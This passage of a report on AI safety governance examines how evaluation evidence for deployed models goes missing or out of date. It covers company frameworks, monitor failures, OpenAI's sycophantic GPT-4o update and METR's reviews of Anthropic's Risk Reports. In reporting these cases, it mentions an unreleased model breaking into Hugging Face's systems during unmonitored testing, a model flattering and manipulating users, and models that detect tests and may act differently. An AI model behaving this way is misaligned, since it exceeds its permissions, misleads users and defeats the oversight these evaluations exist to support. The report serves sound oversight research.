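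Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it decides that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either because the model might pursue harmful goals or because it could automate research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish. As with the nuclear delay, the 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, so slow testing can postpone the deadline without breaking the rule.

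The policy's timing provisions do not specify what happens if a Risk Report is late. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and Anthropic promises to investigate them promptly. The board hears about these employee reports every quarter, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These measures might reveal a pattern of missed deadlines, but an operations team would not quickly learn from them that one test had failed to run.

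OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's safety practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI still bases its approach on its older Preparedness Framework. The new document says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment, which permits assessments but does not schedule them.

*OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a news summary from Blockport, gives more specific intervals. OpenAI will consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and will review the framework itself at least once a year. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new uses increase the risk. The six-month rule is weaker than a requirement to repeat the tests at a set interval, because OpenAI could decide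 that no update is necessary.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which OpenAI's monitoring was not running. OpenAI has since required new monitoring whenever it trains its more capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required.

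The 30-minute target for hazard alerts is one of the few precise figures for urgency in these policies. A similar target for noticing that the monitoring itself is off would be a natural addition. Without one, the absence of an alert after 30 minutes could mean either that the model is behaving well or that nobody switched the monitoring on.

Google DeepMind carries a reassuring result forward until the next regular testing interval. This has a different weakness, because if the next tests are late, someone has to decide whether the old result still holds. The nuclear rule settles this with a date after which an old pass no longer counts.

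California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets longer intervals. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it requires large developers to publish a framework every year for identifying and managing catastrophic risks, according to Aesop Academy (2026). TensorFeed adds that developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, summarizing the risk assessment and any outside evaluator's role. The revenue threshold for covered companies is $500 million. Neither the framework requirement nor the report requirement sets a deadline for rerunning a monthly test that has crashed.

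### Deadlines and penalties

The EU Code sets much more precise deadlines for reporting harm than for supplying missing evidence. After a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must send an initial report within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The transparency rules in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) normally give a company 14 days to answer a request for documentation from a business that builds on its model. For an overdue evaluation, the Code sets only a "reasonable amount of time", and that limit applies only if the Code requires an update.

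There may be good reasons for the Code's approach. A death is a definite event, while an outdated evaluation can be anything from a trivial lapse to the only warning of a dangerous model. A single deadline would be too strict for some outdated evaluations and too lenient for others. The nuclear rule handles this problem by setting an early deadline for evaluating the risk, which allows different decisions afterwards. None of the AI rules described here has a comparable step for a test that failed to run.

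Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers whose turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale.

These powers apply to breaches of the Act, and one missed test would not necessarily be a breach. The Code is voluntary, and according to the AI Office's text, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A fine is therefore more likely to influence whether a company has a working evaluation system than how quickly its staff answer an alert.

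The incident deadlines may also start later than the incident itself. If the 24 June update weakened the assistant's safeguards and somebody used its malware in a serious attack on 3 July, the five days would begin only when the company learned that its assistant was involved. The missing misuse test could have given the company a reason to look, so a company that leaves such tests undone may also be slower to learn of an incident it must report.

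## How evidence about deployed AI models goes missing or out of date

The EU Code calls for a new assessment mainly when a company learns that something has undermined the old one. Many things that can undermine an evaluation happen without any change to the model, so a company that watches only for new models will miss them.

### When the model stays the same

Testers always test a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) together with particular instructions, tools and settings, using particular requests, and any of these can change later. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes that a claim made at release can become outdated without the system ever failing a release test.

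New tools are the simplest case. Suppose the invented company had not changed its model in June but had started letting the assistant run the code it writes. Users who obtained broken malware previously had to repair it themselves, but now the assistant could run the code, read the error message and correct the mistake. June's count of four would describe an assistant that could not do this.

New instructions can also change a model's behaviour. Companies usually give a chat assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. When an update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by editing the system prompt before it replaced the model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A careless edit could presumably make a model's behaviour worse just as quickly.

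People also get better at drawing out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed when testers give it more time to reason or a program that splits the task into steps. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* lists both among the changes that can result in materially different systems under the same model name. A reassuring result therefore shows only that the testers could not get the model to do the task at the time.

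Attackers also improve. The 500 requests in the misuse test imitate the tricks people were using when the test was written. If a user discovers a new wording that gets past the assistant's refusals and posts it online, the old count no longer describes the requests the assistant receives. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives users' adaptation to the system as one reason evidence about AI ages unusually quickly.

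Finally, the test itself can stop being useful. If the 500 requests were online before the developer collected its training data, the model may have learned to refuse those requests but not similar ones. The company might discover this long after the test. A test can also become too easy. If every model refuses nearly all 500 requests, the count can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, asks testers to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider a test, including a leak or the test becoming too easy. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests rotating hidden questions, which would limit the damage from a leak.

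Software can detect only some of these changes. The company controls the files that contain its tools and system prompt, so a program can raise a gap alert when somebody edits them. But none of those files change when a stranger publishes a new trick or a researcher finds the test questions online. Somebody has to look for those events and record them, and an expiry date on every result is a fallback if nobody does.

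### When the model changes

If the model has changed, the old results may not apply at all. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how much of one kind of result still applied after a model changed.

Facchini had language models from five providers act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. In each experiment on changes over time, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so any difference in investment showed a bias. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

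By the second round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth had the same name but a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The replacement models had the same preference to different degrees, and in one case it affected whether the model invested rather than how much.

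The old audit therefore indicated the direction of the bias well but its size poorly. Size matters when a test has a pass mark, because a rise of a fifth would leave a misuse count of four under the company's limit of ten but could push a count of nine over it. The study covers bias in one invented task, so it can't show how quickly a misuse result would go out of date.

Facchini also found that providers' notice periods for changing or retiring a model ranged from zero to six months, and that providers had missed the promised period in both cases Facchini could check. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

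A different model can also answer under the same name. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards could go to another of its models, Opus 4.8. A misuse test consists largely of such requests, so a score labelled "Fable 5" could partly describe Opus 4.8.

A company that rents its model from a provider may never hear about a change to the model that should trigger a gap alert. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it. Until providers do this, the company could send the same small set of requests every day and rerun the full test if the answers change.

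Published research often leaves out the information needed to tell whether its findings still apply. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* examined 40 evaluations published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was typically 281 days old at publication. Only seven of the 40 gave an exact model version, and only three clearly repeated some of the work on a successor model. The 40 were chosen for variety, so these counts can't be applied to research in general. They also describe academic work more than companies' own tests.

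### How long a safety argument holds

Developers sometimes combine their test results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One weak or outdated result can undermine the conclusion, even when many other results appear to support it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, examined how long one model's safety argument should last. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The reviewers pointed out that this awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make a product more useful. Google DeepMind would therefore be working to build some of the abilities whose absence its safety argument depended on.

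AI developers deliberately make each model more capable than the last, which is a strong reason to distrust a fixed period of validity for safety evidence. The reviewers recommended that the safety case explain which observed behaviour would make it invalid. An operations team could then set an alert for that behaviour.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a January 2026 review of 112 studies, found that at most 10% of them connected their safety claims to monitoring of a system in use and to decisions about it. Many did not specify how recent the evidence had to be, though the review gives no count. The studies were collected in August 2025, and several concerned safety arguments in general rather than AI.

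In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues had already proposed a way to connect the two through "dynamic" safety cases, in which software helps people revise the argument as the system changes. Each claim is tied to safety performance indicators, which are measurements collected continually while the system runs. For the invented company, the claim might be that the assistant rarely helps with misuse, and the indicators might be the monthly count and the share of live conversations that reviewers flag. If either exceeded its limit, the company would have to reconsider the claim.

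Such a system still needs a rule for what to do when an indicator stops arriving. Otherwise the safety case would keep displaying the indicator's last good value, like the stuck fuel gauge at Buncefield.

Later work has mostly extended the idea in theory. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates that must include what would require a new check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) argues that safety cases for the most advanced models need attention throughout a system's life, which suggests that this was not yet normal practice.

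*R-BED*, a November 2026 proposal, describes a register in which every piece of evidence has an owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, the system prompt and the tools. When a component changes, the company might only record the change, ask a person to confirm that the result still holds, or repeat the test, depending on the size of the change and how much the evidence relied on that component.

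This would help a company avoid needless gap alerts. If the invented company corrected a spelling mistake in its system prompt, a person could confirm June's result in a minute. If it let the assistant run code, the register would require a new test. But somebody has to list the dependencies correctly beforehand, and if they forgot one, an outdated result would still look valid.

### Monitors that run but have no effect

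Many AI applications also have runtime monitors, which inspect messages and actions as they happen and can block them. These monitors can fail while appearing to work. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, an October study, Liao (2026) looked for cases in which a monitor ran but the evidence never reached the decision it was meant to inform.

Liao started from public repairs to the software that developers use to build AI applications. For each suspected fault, Liao sent the same harmless marker through the last version before the repair and the repaired version. Liao counted a case only if the earlier version missed the marker or failed to act on it, and the repaired version did neither.

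The study confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of software projects. In 14 of them, the fault affected a decision such as whether to block a message or stop an action. In the other four, evidence went missing from a later safety check or from a record that people or software might consult. The faults had four general causes:

- The evidence was in a part of the data that the monitor did not read.
- The monitor detected the marker, but the software did not pass the result to the step that should have acted on it.
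- The software held two descriptions of the same event, and the monitor relied on the wrong one.
- The software accepted a new type of input, such as images, that the monitor did not inspect.

Liao warns that these counts do not measure how common such faults are. The study selected cases that were practical to reproduce, and it could find only faults that somebody had already noticed and repaired. A random batch of 55 code changes produced no confirmed cases, and a later search of 300 recent changes produced one more, with three still under investigation. The study also does not show that updates broke these monitors, because it did not establish that any of the 18 had worked earlier.

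The cases do show that a simple check can be misleading. Liao examined five of them in more detail, and in all five the software passed its ordinary tests despite the fault. A heartbeat that confirmed only that the monitor was running would have missed these faults too. To detect such a fault, the company would have to send a harmless marker through the whole system and check that the right action follows. It would need a separate marker for each type of input, since a marker in a text message can't show whether the monitor inspects images.

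### A behaviour that nobody had to test

A 2025 update to ChatGPT is a well-documented example of a missing evaluation. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a version of its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

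No evaluation in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The evaluations it did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's staff watched the model closely after the release, and by Sunday 27 April they could see something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a faulty model could reach a great many people within a few days.

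A gap alert would not have helped, because sycophancy was not on the list of required tests. OpenAI already knew enough to add it. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Comparing the rules with the list of tests would probably have exposed the omission. The invented company could catch such omissions by checking that every behaviour it forbids has at least one test.

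A sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. OpenAI already had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch, and it might have treated a bad sycophancy score the same way. After the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement.

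The testers' doubts also make it harder to separate a missing evaluation from a sign of danger. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, but it had a weak sign that something was wrong. Either might have seemed tolerable alone, but together they were a better reason to wait, because the missing test could have settled the doubts.

### Faults that users noticed first

Between early August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, and the company's existing checks did not catch the problem. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's technical report, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

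Anthropic's status notices, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), describe two faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became more common from 29 August. The other affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) on 12 September that it had found the causes and put fixes in place, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

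The symptoms differed between models and between customer platforms, which made the causes hard to find. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults straight away, and numerous user reports played a large part in identifying them. The faults made answers worse, but the accounts do not describe any failure of safeguards. Still, the faults show that the infrastructure around a model can change its behaviour for a month, which is another way for an evaluation result to become outdated.

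Intermittent faults are especially hard to detect with periodic tests. Suppose the invented company's safeguards have stopped working on one server, which receives one request in 100. About five of the misuse test's 500 requests would reach it. Even if the assistant fulfilled all five, the number of fulfilled requests would rise only from four to about nine, and the test would still pass. If users made 100,000 misuse requests in the same month, about 1,000 would reach the faulty server.

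The test could also miss the fault completely if it used a different route to the model than customers do. The company should send at least some test requests through every platform where it offers the assistant, and record which server answered each one. A cluster of failures on one server would then stand out even if the total number of failures was within the limit.

### A public report that left out some doubt

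Evidence can also lose information before it reaches the people who rely on it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found an example in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, part of which covered whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it can leave less time to test each new model.

The public version of the report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that Anthropic gave METR. The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly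 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The invented company could lose similar detail if its dashboard showed only the word "pass". Its limit is ten, so a count of exactly ten would pass, but another 500 requests of the same kind might easily produce thirteen. If the dashboard also showed the count and its margin of error, the operations team could treat an ageing result that passed narrowly as more urgent than one that passed comfortably.

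METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic had a plausible commercial reason for withholding evidence, and an outside organisation had seen it, so it would be too harsh to assume the worst, as buyers should in Grossman's theory of the apple seller. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, although readers can't check all of the reasoning behind them. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a team at the invented company had good reason to keep a misuse result confidential, it could likewise let one independent person see the result and report whether the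 assistant had passed.

A published result can also be too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR considered the survey nearly uninformative about the overall risk because of problems such as its sample size and wording. Software that checked only whether a result existed would not have detected these problems.

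METR's reviews appeared roughly three months after the reports they examined. Since Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, an outside correction may arrive when the next report is almost due.

### What companies publish

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer skipped an evaluation or ran it and kept the result private. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined which results developers had made public. It distinguished tests of what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards from tests of whether the safeguards work. A developer needs both, since a model may seem safe only because it is not very capable, or only because no determined attacker has tried to get past its safeguards yet.

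| Developer and model | Published safety results |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results from before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | Results from before safeguards only |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results from after safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A brief statement that tests had found no meaningful help for attackers |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results from after safeguards only |
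| DeepSeek, R1 | None |

The survey dates from July 2025 and describes models that have since been replaced, so it is not a guide to what these companies publish now. It still shows that "the developer has published safety tests" can mean very different things. A business that builds on another company's model should therefore list the specific results it needs and treat each missing one as a gap.

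Bowen and colleagues then tested four models themselves. They estimated each model's knowledge with questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, and turned those questions into realistic harmful requests to see how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 scored highest on the questions, with 70% to 75% correct. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of the harmful requests, while o1 and the other two models complied with fewer than 15%.

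Either test alone would have missed this difference. GPT-4o performed much like o1 on the knowledge test, and a high compliance rate would have been less worrying in a model that knew little chemistry. Bowen and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation, and that their thresholds for classifying the models were arbitrary.

### What monitoring teams still lack

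Public documents reveal little about how companies monitor their models from day to day. The best account comes from workshops that Rao and colleagues analysed in NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and had more than 250 participants, including developers, businesses that use AI, outside evaluators and government staff.

The participants had not settled some basic questions that a gap alert depends on. One asked "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" and another asked how often to re-evaluate a model. They also asked whether to re-evaluate on a schedule or after particular events. An organisation that can't answer these questions can't write a rule for when a result counts as missing or outdated.

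Some of the obstacles are technical. To notice that a model has got worse, a team needs a record of how well it worked at the start and a limit on how far its performance may drift. The team also needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and for a deployed system those may arrive late, cost too much or never exist. The invented company partly avoids this difficulty by sending the same 500 requests each month, but a fixed test can leak or become too easy.

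A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models recognised that they were being tested, which raised the suspicion that they behaved differently in ordinary use. A recent, complete and properly recorded result could therefore still misdescribe the deployed model. More frequent testing would not solve that problem, but tests that more closely resemble real requests might.

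Participants also said that monitoring is expensive enough that some organisations may avoid it, and that outside evaluations are often done only once. They asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems found. These are reasons to expect long gaps, especially in small organisations, because a company with nobody responsible for evaluations may have nobody to receive the alert.

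The workshops show which problems practitioners recognise, but not how common those problems are. Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what people said, and for two of the three workshops the organisers had invited people for their knowledge of monitoring. Organisations that do not monitor their models were probably less likely to attend.

### How often a gap hides a danger

Nobody appears to have measured how often a real danger went undetected because an AI evaluation was missing. Liao's 18 cases and the four models that Bowen and colleagues tested were chosen to show that a problem can occur, so neither can be used to estimate how often it does. OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model shows that harmful behaviour can go undetected when an evaluation is missing, but there is no count of the releases that lacked some evaluation and turned out to be fine.

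Companies could collect the figures they need without much extra work. Each time a required result was missing, they would record why, run the test on a saved copy of the model and note whether the model failed. They would then compare the failure rate on these late tests with the rate on tests that ran on time. A missing result would itself be a warning sign if models failed the late tests much more often, but neutral evidence, like the network faults in the earlier calculations, if they failed them no more often.

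The company would have to rerun every missing test. If staff reran only the tests they expected the model to pass, the figures would make gaps look safer than they are. The company would need to count separately any gaps that nobody could test afterwards, such as an outage in the recording of live conversations.

A single company would also learn too slowly, because it would need more than twelve years to collect the 150 clean reruns in the earlier calculation. Twenty companies that pooled their records could collect them in about eight months. The pooled average might still be wrong for the most capable models, which are few and whose gaps could do the most harm, so the records would have to identify the type of model and test.

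Pooling would also require companies to admit that they had missed tests and, in some cases, that a dangerous model had been in use in the meantime. Workshop participants complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as another reason to keep information private. Companies might be somewhat less reluctant if a trusted outsider collected the records and published only the totals.
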